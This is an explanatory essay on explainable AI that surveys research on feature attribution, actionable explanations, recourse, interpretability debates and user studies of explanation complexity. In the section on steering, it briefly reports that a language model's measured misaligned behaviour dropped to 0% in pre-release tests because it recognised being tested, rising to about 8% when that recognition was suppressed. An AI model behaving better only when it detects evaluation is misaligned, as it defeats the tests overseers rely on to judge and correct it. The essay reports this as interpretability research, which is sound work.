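# Explanations people can act on when the model is complex

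## Why a complex model is hard to explain in a way people can use

An explanation of an AI model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model turns an input into an output. A doctor may need one to decide whether to override a risk score, an engineer to repair a classifier, and a loan applicant to learn what would change the bank's decision. Research on producing such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It remains difficult because a modern model uses far more information than anyone can read.

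Suppose an email program sorts messages into folders based on which of 10,000 words they contain. Nobody will read 10,000 entries to find out why one message landed in the wrong folder. The program could show only the ten words that counted most for that message and let the user delete a word or lower its weight. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) discuss a hypothetical model of this size and point out the drawback that the model would still use the words it doesn't show.

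The *model representation* is everything inside the sorter that it uses to choose a folder for a message: its features, the weights on them and, if the sorter is a neural network, its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output). A *feature* is a piece of information the model uses. In the sorter, each feature is an input variable, the count of one word. In work on neural networks, "feature" often means a direction in the internal activations, so it helps to check which sense a writer intends. A *concept* is a property with a human name, such as "striped" or "about hockey", that people use to describe what a model has detected. The sorter has a feature for the word "stanley", which a hockey fan connects with the Stanley Cup, but it has no feature for hockey itself.

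If each of the ten words comes with a number, the list is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores each feature's contribution to one output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) represents an attribution as a vector with one score per input dimension, so the ten-word list keeps ten of the vector's 10,000 entries.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic to describe how well an explanation, such as the ten-word list, matches the model. *Soundness* is how far each statement in the explanation is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"). *Completeness* is how much of what the model uses and does the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). The list is sound if its numbers are the sorter's real weights, but it is very incomplete. Describing a neural network as if it were a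 decision tree reduces soundness, because the description fits a different model. Machine-learning papers often call soundness "faithfulness", though some include completeness in that term. Subhash and colleagues, for example, also count partial information as a failure of faithfulness.

A sound list can still mislead. The sorters that Kulesza's group built for their email studies use naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up evidence word by word. With two folders, hockey (H) and baseball (B), the score for a message *d* is

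$$\log\frac{\Pr(H\mid d)}{\Pr(B\mid d)}=\log\frac{\Pr(H)}{\Pr(B)}+\sum_n f_n\log\frac{\Pr(w_n\mid H)}{\Pr(w_n\mid B)}$$

where $f_n$ is how often word $w_n$ occurs in the message and the first term on the right reflects how full each folder already is. A positive score means hockey. Say the folders are equally full, the ten strongest words each add 0.5, and 190 weaker words each subtract 0.03. The ten contribute 5, the others take away 5.7, and the message goes to baseball. Every line of the ten-word explanation is true, and every line points to the wrong folder. A reader would naturally assume that the missing words hardly matter, which nobody told them. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, treat this kind of unstated inference as a problem in its own right and pair explanations to counteract it.

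The reason not to show all 200 words is *explanation complexity*, the number of features, rules or concepts a user must read and combine. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort, but they admit that the formulas in use mostly measure size.

A *mental model* is a user's picture of how the system works, which they use to predict its behaviour. *Diligent use* means attending to an explanation closely enough to predict, question or correct the AI model, instead of glancing at the explanation and accepting the output. Designers cannot assume diligent use, because people often ignore AI explanations, much as they skip privacy policies, as Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) note in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*.

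### Many parts, interacting parts, nameless parts

A model can be hard to explain because it has very many parts, because its parts interact, or because people have no names for them. Each of these problems stops users at a different point.

The mildest difficulty is that a model can have too many parts to look through. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, observe that even when a naive Bayes model uses thousands of words, anyone can look up the sign and size of a word's weight to see what would change if that word had been missing. The user can read each weight but lacks a way to find the one that matters.

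People can find it harder to decide what to change in a model than to make the change. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues watched 22 students with no computer-science background, working in 11 pairs, try to correct an email sorter. The sorter showed a great many bars, one for each word's importance, which users could drag up or down. In 40 minutes, the average pair filed about 16 messages and hit 29 barriers, which were moments when their talk showed they were stuck. Trouble choosing which word or message to change accounted for 40% of the barriers, and trouble working the bars for 12%. Afterwards, 16 of the 22 students reported difficulty telling which words were important.

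This exploratory study had no smaller model for comparison, so it cannot show how fast the difficulty grows with model size. The study is old, but that matters less because the sorter was about as transparent as a learned model gets, and people still could not find the right place to intervene.

Another 28% of the barriers in that study came from trouble foreseeing or tracing what a change would do. One participant marked a word as required and asked, "Why didn't it change it?" Here the words did not even interact: each adds its own term to the score, as in the formula above, and the confusion arose because one word affects many messages at once. Interactions make things worse, because the effect of changing one feature then depends on the values of others. Weld and Bansal discuss a family of models that allows a limited amount of this:

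$$y=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A user can view each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map for a pair of features. With a few dozen features, a patient expert can inspect all of these plots, but with 10,000 features there are 49,995,000 possible pairs. A deep neural network can also combine more than two features at a time, and Weld and Bansal judge that people cannot simulate models that combine millions of features in this way. How well a person can predict a model's output for a given input is usually called *simulatability*.

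For many models, it is unsafe to assume that raising a feature with a large positive attribution score will raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a broad class of attribution methods can be unreliable for inferring what a model does when a feature changes. The class includes methods whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which the paper calls "complete" (a different sense from the one defined above). In one of its examples, a user wants to know whether a model's output is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. The scores on those pixels may not settle this. Altering the pixels and running the model again would be a more direct test.

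A complex model is also hard to explain when its parts have no names. Users already know what words mean, but a single pixel means almost nothing to them, and a direction in a network's activations means nothing until someone works out what it responds to. Weld and Bansal attribute the inscrutability of deep networks to our not knowing what the hidden features denote. They add that some useful features, such as textures, may have no satisfying description, so an explanation might have to coin new terms or show patches of images. A user may find the influential part, and even learn by experiment what happens when it changes, and still be unable to tell whether the model should be using it.

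These problems need different remedies. Ranking features by importance helps a user find one to edit, but it doesn't show what else the edit will change. The problems persist with newer methods. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a 24-participant study of explanations for image models, was motivated by information overload, a gap between pixels and meaning, and too little room for users to explore.

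### Understanding an explanation without being able to act on it, and the reverse

An *actionable explanation* lets its user choose and carry out a step that serves the user's goal. Understanding alone is not enough for this, and it is not always necessary.

A user can understand an explanation and still be unable to act on it. A common technique fits a small, readable model to the behaviour of a large one and shows the user the small one. If the user spots a weight that is plainly wrong and corrects it, only the small model changes. Weld and Bansal think it unlikely that anyone will find a general way to carry such an edit back into the large model, because many different large models could lie behind the same small one. The obstacle can also be as simple as the interface. In EluciDebug, the email prototype of Kulesza and colleagues (2015), the panel explaining why a message went to a folder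 was read-only, and users had to make their edits in another panel.

Many explanation interfaces let people read an explanation but do little else with it. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), a systematic survey, reports that fewer than half of the explanation interfaces in the publications it covers are interactive, and that many of those offer little more than clicking through a fixed sequence. Adding interaction takes more than adding a button, because each new kind of interaction needs a system behind it that can carry it out. *X-SYS* (2026), a reference architecture for interactive explanation systems, makes this constraint central to its design.

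The loan applicant is the reverse case. Subhash and colleagues describe an explanation that lists features the applicant could change to get the loan. The list should be short and contain no false positives, meaning that the decision should change if the applicant acts on it. Someone could follow such a list exactly and learn nothing about how the bank's model weighs income against debt. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) distinguish functional mental models, which are enough for using a thing, from structural ones, which include how and why it works. A novice who believes that a computer keeps only what they save will save before switching off, without needing to know how disks work.

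People can understand an explanation without being able to act on it, but if they can't act on it, they may not study it. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) expect users to ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them, and they argue for making explanations editable partly because this gives people a reason to do so.

### The race against model complexity

Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations may never catch up with model complexity. An explanation of a prediction translates the model's computation into terms people use in their work, and it also compresses it. Because models can grow without limit but readers can take in only so much, an explanation of a given form must leave out a larger share of what went into the prediction as models grow. Pictures sometimes convey more than text for the same effort, which reduces the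 loss but doesn't change the trend.

Sarkar argues that full access to the model doesn't solve the problem either. Engineers can in principle replay any decision and inspect every number in it, but the numbers are at the wrong level of abstraction and somebody still has to summarise them. The training data are also too large to read. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 245 billion words, and Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read them all.

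Sarkar argues that it is less of a problem than it seems when explanations can't keep up with complex models. People give each other satisfactory explanations without any access to their own neurons. For example, "my bus was cancelled" is enough to explain a late arrival. Useful models tend to come before explanations of them, and a model can be useful even when it is wrong, as epicycles were for predicting the planets. Explanations also take labour and computing time, and most technology does mundane work where mistakes do little harm. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies from 2012 in which people using recommenders and search autocompletion rarely wanted explanations.

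The compression argument seems right about explanations that try to convey everything behind a prediction, but it is much weaker against an explanation built for one action. The loan applicant's list need not get longer when the bank switches to a bigger model, although it may become harder to compute and check. The evidence for the ceiling is also weaker than Sarkar suggests. Sarkar cites a 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues for the finding that too much information overwhelms users, but the participants who received the soundest and most complete explanations generally built the best mental models. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, who take Sarkar's worry seriously, suggest that users may not need the algorithm explained. It could be enough for them to know the model's limitations or to be able to test it with their own inputs.

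Others think that people should not rely on models nobody can explain for decisions where an error could harm someone's health or take away their liberty. Sarkar reports two versions of this view. Rudin (2019) objects that a second model used to explain the first may not reflect what the first is doing, and argues that people should build interpretable models from the start. Baecker (2021) argues for keeping AI out of risky applications.

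Weld and Bansal illustrate their worry with a model of the additive kind described above, which Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model predicted a *lower* risk for patients with a history of asthma, probably because they tend to receive prompt and aggressive treatment for lung trouble, and the data had no variable for that. Although the model was highly accurate on its test set, it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not had such treatment. A doctor could catch the error because "asthma" was a separate term with a visible effect, and an expert could fix it by setting the term to zero. If the same pattern had been spread over thousands of unnamed activations, the test score could have been just as good, but a doctor would have had no separate asthma term in which to spot the error.

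This one case shows that high measured accuracy is a poor reason to go without an explanation, but it cannot establish that interpretable models are good enough for every dangerous task. Weld and Bansal themselves expect that problems with thousands or millions of features will probably force people to use inscrutable models, leaving after-the-fact explanation as perhaps the only option. Sarkar grants that explanation is key where errors have serious consequences, but doubts that a good interpretable model is always available for such work. That remains in dispute, as does whether, when there is none, people should accept an opaque model with an approximate explanation or do without the model. Sarkar also notes that larger models are becoming more general, so the same one may serve in both trivial and dangerous roles. Whoever deploys it then has to settle the question separately for each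 use, because a single rule would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

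## Deciding who will act and on what

A designer needs to know whose decision an explanation should change before shortening it. A goal like "help people understand the credit model" is too broad to guide the choice of which facts to keep. If the goal is to help a loan officer notice when the model has missed something important about an applicant, the designer can choose facts by whether they help the officer do that.

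Designers can easily guess wrong about what people need for a decision. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers mock screens of a system that recommends drug doses or course placements, and interviewed them about what they would do with the information. From the answers, the researchers identified 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. Participants most often asked for material from outside the model, such as practice guidelines, research papers and state averages. One doctor pointed out that a pain specialist's rejection of a recommendation means more than a third-year resident's. A designer who explained only the model's variables would have missed all of this. However, the participants were imagining a situation, so what they asked for may differ from what would improve their decisions.

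Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 changes of mind as actions in these interviews, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 steps outside it. One doctor expected to trust the application more after seeing its variables, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." Counting a change of mind makes sense when a doctor thinks of another treatment, but counting trust is riskier, because an explanation that merely raises trust does so for wrong outputs too. That encourages *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong outputs. It is safer to design for a step that somebody can observe.

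### Five actions and the least each one requires

Someone deciding whether to *accept or override an output* has to judge whether that output is wrong. They need the few facts that moved it most, so they can check them, and any important fact the model lacked. The doctor in Weld and Bansal's pneumonia example could distrust the low risk score after seeing that asthma had lowered it. The designer can leave out how the model treats other cases. The designer can also leave out weak features, unless together they would reverse the output, as the 190 weak words did in the email sorter.

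A person who wants to change their own circumstances needs *recourse*, a feasible set of steps that would get them a different decision. They need to know which changes would be enough and for how long, since a bank, for example, may replace its model. They don't need to know the reasons behind the model's weights or about features they cannot change. False advice does more harm here than missing advice, because someone who pays off a debt on bad advice has spent the money and still has no loan.

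*Correcting the model* means changing how it treats future cases, for example by relabelling training data or editing a weight. The user needs to know what caused the error, whether they can edit it, and which other outputs the edit will change. The students who struggled with the email sorter in 2011 mostly lacked a way to choose where to edit or to predict the effect. The designer can leave out of the explanation any part of the model that neither contributes to the error nor changes with the edit.

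An engineer who wants to *steer or repair a model's internals* works directly on its activations or weights. *Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The engineer must know where to intervene, how the intervention changes the output and what else it damages, but often doesn't need to understand the rest of the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues give an example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic tested its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted from the activations a direction linked to that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts and understood very little else about what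 was happening.

Finding the relevant information inside a model does not guarantee that its errors can be fixed. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards. Yet a simple classifier trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2% (the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one). At the strongest setting, pushing the activations along a direction that distinguished caught hazards from missed ones fixed 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught.

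Basu and colleagues also tried a model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts. On doctor-written hazard cases, suppressing the concepts most associated with hazards fixed 17 of 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had correctly detected. Suppressing random concepts worked about as well. I would not say, as the paper does, that the model "knows" about the hazards it misses, because both models are small and a classifier can find information in activations that the model never uses.

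 A named concept becomes a control only once someone has shown that changing it has the intended effect.

Someone who *contests a decision* asks a person to reconsider it. They need grounds, such as an error in their data, and must know who has to respond. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention. If the dispute is over a wrong record, the designer can leave the model's internals out of the explanation. A complaint about discrimination also needs comparisons between groups, because one person's file cannot show a pattern.

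Explanations seldom include such grounds. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) used earlier surveys to link ten kinds of information to actions such as contesting a decision, requesting an audit or reporting a bias. One of their loan examples discloses that the model learned from 10,000 applications to banks in the southeastern United States and may not represent other regions. They found no more than two papers with explanations that covered such assumptions or responsibility for the model.

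### One credit model, five explanations

Suppose a bank's neural network uses 300 input variables to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance is 20% or higher, and one applicant's is 24%.

| Action | Who acts | What they need | What the designer can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or override | Loan officer | A £6,000 card balance and a missed payment raise the estimate most; the model has no input for the permanent job the applicant has just started | Activations; other applicants' files |
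| Change circumstances | Applicant | Cutting the card balance to £4,000 would lower the estimate to 18%, if nothing else changes | Activations; inputs the applicant cannot change |
| Correct the model | Credit analyst | The training data count price-comparison quotes as loan applications; fixing this would change a known set of past decisions | Advice to this applicant; unrelated inputs |
| Steer or repair internals | Engineer | One direction in the activations responds to short credit histories and raises estimates for people who go on to repay; weakening it has a measured cost in missed defaults | Advice to this applicant; directions the repair leaves alone |
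| Contest | Applicant | The missed payment belongs to somebody else; without it the estimate is 17%; a named office must review the case | Activations; ways to reduce the card balance |

The applicant and the engineer need different parts of the same model representation. Write the network as $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $x$ is the applicant's inputs, $h(x)$ the activations at some layer and $g$ the rest of the network. The applicant looks for a feasible change $\delta$ to their own inputs such that

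$$f(x+\delta)<0.20$$

The engineer looks at a direction $v$ in the activations and measures, over thousands of applicants,

$$g(h(x)-\alpha v)-g(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The applicant cannot touch $v$, and the engineer has no use for one person's $\delta$. Trimming the engineer's explanation will therefore never produce the applicant's, however carefully the designer trims it.

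The same person needs different facts for different actions. A tool that advises applicants on what to change would sensibly leave out a missed payment, since they can't undo it. But if the record is wrong, the missed payment is their best ground for appeal, and a tool designed only for recourse would have hidden it from them.

### What makes interpretability research actionable

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks, often by studying their internals. Orgad and colleagues call such research actionable when its findings about a model help someone decide what to do for a purpose outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that a person would not have made without the insight. A discovery that only helps other researchers interpret models does not qualify.

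They treat actionability as a matter of degree, with two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action is useful. For the credit model, "this direction may matter for fairness" is neither concrete nor validated. "Subtract half of this direction for applicants with under two years of credit history" is concrete. It would also be validated if a trial on past applicants showed that the bank would refuse fewer reliable borrowers without accepting more defaulters.

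Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to name their audience, and they distinguish five:

| Audience | Example of an action | What the audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Curate training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to modify behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
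| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the reasoning; refine their workflow | Explanations in terms of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust behaviour | A high-level reason in ordinary words; an interface for steering |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

The loan applicant has no clear place in this table, because an applicant may never use the bank's model and only receive its decision. "End users" comes closest, but the needs listed there suit someone who uses the system directly.

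### When the person affected does the acting

Research on recourse uses "actionable" in an older sense, which focuses on what the applicant can do. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) call an explanation of a decision actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. The person takes these actions while the model stays the same. Orgad and colleagues also count changes to the model, so a finding that helps the bank retrain its network could be actionable in their sense even if it gives a refused applicant nothing to do.

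Singh and colleagues tried to measure actionability with a questionnaire. They began with 22 questions drawn from fields such as patient education and security advice, and reduced them to seven statements. People rate whether the information is clear, gives the reasons for the decision, fits their circumstances, is socially appropriate, helps them correct misunderstandings, points to at least one feasible action, and lets them break an action into steps.

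They tested the questionnaire with 165 online participants on loan decisions and predictions that an employee would resign. Participants saw three types of explanation: a typical case from the data, a *counterfactual explanation* (what change to the input would have changed the output) or a directive explanation, which recommends steps towards making that change. One group picked the more actionable of two explanations and generally preferred directives to counterfactuals, and counterfactuals to typical cases. Another group used the questionnaire, and their ratings of directives and counterfactuals did not differ significantly on most statements, but directives did better on breaking an action into steps. People may be able to work out what to do from a counterfactual but still want help with how to do it.

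The ratings also depended on who was supposed to act. In the loan scenarios, participants imagined being the applicant and found typical cases less personally relevant than the other explanations. In the resignation scenarios, they imagined being the employee's supervisor, and that difference disappeared.

Singh and colleagues state that they measured *perceived* actionability, since nobody in the study had to act or live with the result. This is a serious limit because the people rating the advice can't check whether it is true. A false promise that paying £2,000 off a card will secure the loan could score highly on all seven statements. The questionnaire can help a designer find vague or irrelevant advice, but only a test against the model and the bank's actual decisions can show whether the advice works.

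### Should action be the goal?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability should aim at action. The debate intensified in late 2025, when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and picks a "proxy task" on which today's models can show progress. It tries the simplest method first, which may just be changing a prompt.

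The team's main evidence is its own disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into directions, called features, that researchers hope to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring how accurately they reconstructed the activations, but learned little from better scores about what the method was good for. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at some, such as making classifiers more robust, but were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

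David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered with a defence of research that has no application in view. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), he compares the field to Venetian glassmaking. Spectacles and military spyglasses had obvious uses, but Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. When he did, he saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because for the first time people can take apart a second example of intelligence. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a related objection, that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world.

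The Galileo story supports less than it appears to. When a reader objected that Galileo had long been working on major questions about the heavens, Bau agreed and added that context to his essay. The story also describes a success, and nobody has counted the projects driven by curiosity that led nowhere. The pragmatic side has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on one team's judgement of its own past work.

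The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind still supports curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. The speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also denies that the change means doing only applied work. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They want to use actionability to track the field's impact, and they don't require every project to be actionable immediately.

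The remaining question is when to apply the yardstick. Orgad and colleagues give the example of Geva and colleagues (2021), who described certain network layers as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored content. Their paper recommended no specific action, but it later helped inspire methods for editing facts in language models. A requirement to show results within two weeks might have ended such a project. But waiting ten years to judge projects would give funders little help in choosing between them now. An explanation for a refused loan applicant needs to be useful now, because the applicant already has a decision to make.

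## Finding out how much detail users can handle

A loan officer may judge a credit score better with five facts than with two, but worse with fifty. Designers can't reliably guess when added detail starts to hurt, so several research groups have shown people different amounts of detail about a model and measured how they used it. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used small models, such as linear regressions, so they provide little evidence about which parts of a large neural network to show. They do show how adding detail affects readers, whose attention is just as limited with newer models.

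### The same prices from two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two features (here, input variables) and others a model with eight. Some saw the coefficients, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone could read all eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature model was

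$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000$$

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added six more terms. The researchers picked apartments for which both models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. So, with one exception, everybody saw the same predictions, and any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

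The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the people with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction $m$, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If $u_m$ is the guess and $u_a$ the final estimate, then

$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m|\qquad\text{deviation}=|m-u_a|$$

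A low simulation error means that the person can predict the model, while a low deviation means that they follow it, which is good only when the model is roughly right. The last two apartments tested whether people would follow the model when it was wrong, because each had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model did not account for that. The twelfth, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, and $700,000 of that comes from the second and third bathrooms.

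People who saw the two coefficients predicted the model's prices better than anyone else, but this did not help them use the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model's prices were on average closer to the truth than people's own estimates, so following it would have helped. People with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see coefficients corrected the inflated price *less* than people who couldn't (p = 0.003, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone). On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but people with no model estimated the apartment's price better than people who had one.

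The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York's prices had confused participants. The results were much the same.

In both experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output. They also deviated most from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparisons, although it appeared twice. Whether people could see coefficients at all affected how well they caught the model's mistakes, but the number of features had no strong effect.

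A designer who tests only how well users can predict a model's output would have chosen the two-feature model with visible workings for a loan officer, who would then have been more likely to accept a bad score. The size of that risk for professionals is uncertain because the participants were laypeople. They were also paid $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to use the model carefully.

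### Why people missed the extra bathrooms

The researchers had two possible explanations for the missed errors. One was information overload, with the coefficients drawing attention away from the apartment's odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could still see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final price. People who knew the coefficients had guessed the prediction accurately, so the number they saw was too high a price for the apartment, while the others had often guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout.

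In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard that there was a model. They then saw each prediction and could revise their estimate. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the revised one. It is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price. The visible two-feature model again got no more weight than the hidden eight-feature one. But people who saw coefficients were no longer significantly worse at correcting the two unusual apartments.

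This result is encouraging for asking users to make an estimate first, which is one of several prompts that make them think before they see an output. The cause is still unclear. The result fits overload, because people had looked at each apartment before any coefficients could distract them. It also fits anchoring, because they had their own estimate on the screen instead of a guess about the model.

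The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask for a guess. Everyone had the two-feature model, with or without its coefficients. Half also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected the inflated prices less. With it, people corrected the prices more, and the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

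So anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain the result, and people could correct the price once something pointed them to the problem. "Overload" may still be the wrong word, because the visible model in this experiment had only two coefficients and a constant. Perhaps a neat sum looked like a good reason for the price, and people stopped checking. The red message would help in that case too.

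A designer can act on the result by flagging unusual cases, even without knowing which account is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find them. A bank could warn its officers when an applicant's combination of circumstances was rare in the training data. However, the researchers knew exactly where their model would fail and wrote the message to match. A warning that often appears for harmless cases or misses harmful ones would probably help less.

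### Is 32 concepts the limit?

Explanations of image classifiers often use concepts instead of pixels. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that uses a weighted sum of 37 concepts to explain why a model labelled a picture "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the last concept on the list, a flower, subtracts 0.1.

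In one study, 125 Mechanical Turk workers saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images with no concepts. For each of ten pictures, people in the concept groups marked which concepts were present while the screen added up the scores for four possible labels. They then chose the label they thought the model had given.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model's label |
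|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

People took more than two and a half times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and they were no more accurate. They also overlooked more of what was in the picture. Their accuracy might have fallen if they had needed to do the sums themselves instead of having them done on screen. For the concept groups, the researchers took the label with the highest score as the person's prediction, so the accuracy figures mostly reflect how well people marked the concepts.

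Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts in an explanation, whereas existing methods use 112 to 1,197. They based this limit partly on a second task, in which people saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model and picked the one they preferred. Most participants (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

The limit of 32 concepts is less firm than it sounds. Nobody in the study tried to use an explanation with more than 32, so the results can't show at what point performance collapses. Some of the large sets are also vocabularies from which a method draws its labels, so a reader need not see every entry. For this task, the evidence better supports stopping at eight concepts, since adding more brought no benefit. Even eight may be too many, because the researchers tested no shorter list.

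### Some details cost more than others

Counting features or concepts treats them all as equally hard to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity matter most. They wrote decision sets, collections of "if this, then that" rules, by hand to control each property separately. They varied the number and length of the lines, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often terms repeated. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and this ranking held across tasks and subject areas.

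Suppose the bank has this rule: "Refuse if the card balance is over £5,000, there is a missed payment and the job is less than a year old." A designer might shorten it to "Refuse if the applicant is stretched and unsettled" and define the two words in a box below. The reader then has to remember both definitions while checking the file. Familiar names don't have this problem, since a hockey fan needs no definition of "hockey". A newly invented label should count as extra load, even when it shortens the text.

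Abdul and colleagues tried to measure this kind of load for charts with COGAM, a method that works with the curves of additive models. A straight line is easy to take in because one slope describes it, while a curve that rises, dips and levels off has several parts to remember. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), COGAM counts these "visual cognitive chunks" and produces a mixture of a few straight-line factors and some smoother curves.

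The designer can then compare versions of the model by accuracy and estimated load. If one version is as accurate as another and has fewer chunks, there is little reason to keep the other. If removing a bend in the curve for age makes the model noticeably worse at predicting default, the bend may be worth the load it adds. In simulations on four datasets, Abdul and colleagues found versions that reduced the load without reducing accuracy.

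This improves on counting features, because ten straight lines may be easier to read than three tangled curves. It also changes the model itself, so the simpler chart still accurately describes the model the bank uses. But an estimate of load only predicts how much work an explanation takes to read. Finding out whether the explanation helps loan officers catch more wrong scores requires a test with officers.

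### Data scientists misread the charts too

Some of these limits also apply to experts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two common tools to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One tool drew the curves of an additive model. The other used SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, to explain a different model of similar accuracy.

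The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

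Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who were given charts and tutorials. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on the chart for a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. For some participants, the researchers had shuffled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered participants' confidence in the model but made no significant difference to how ready they thought it was for deployment. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready.

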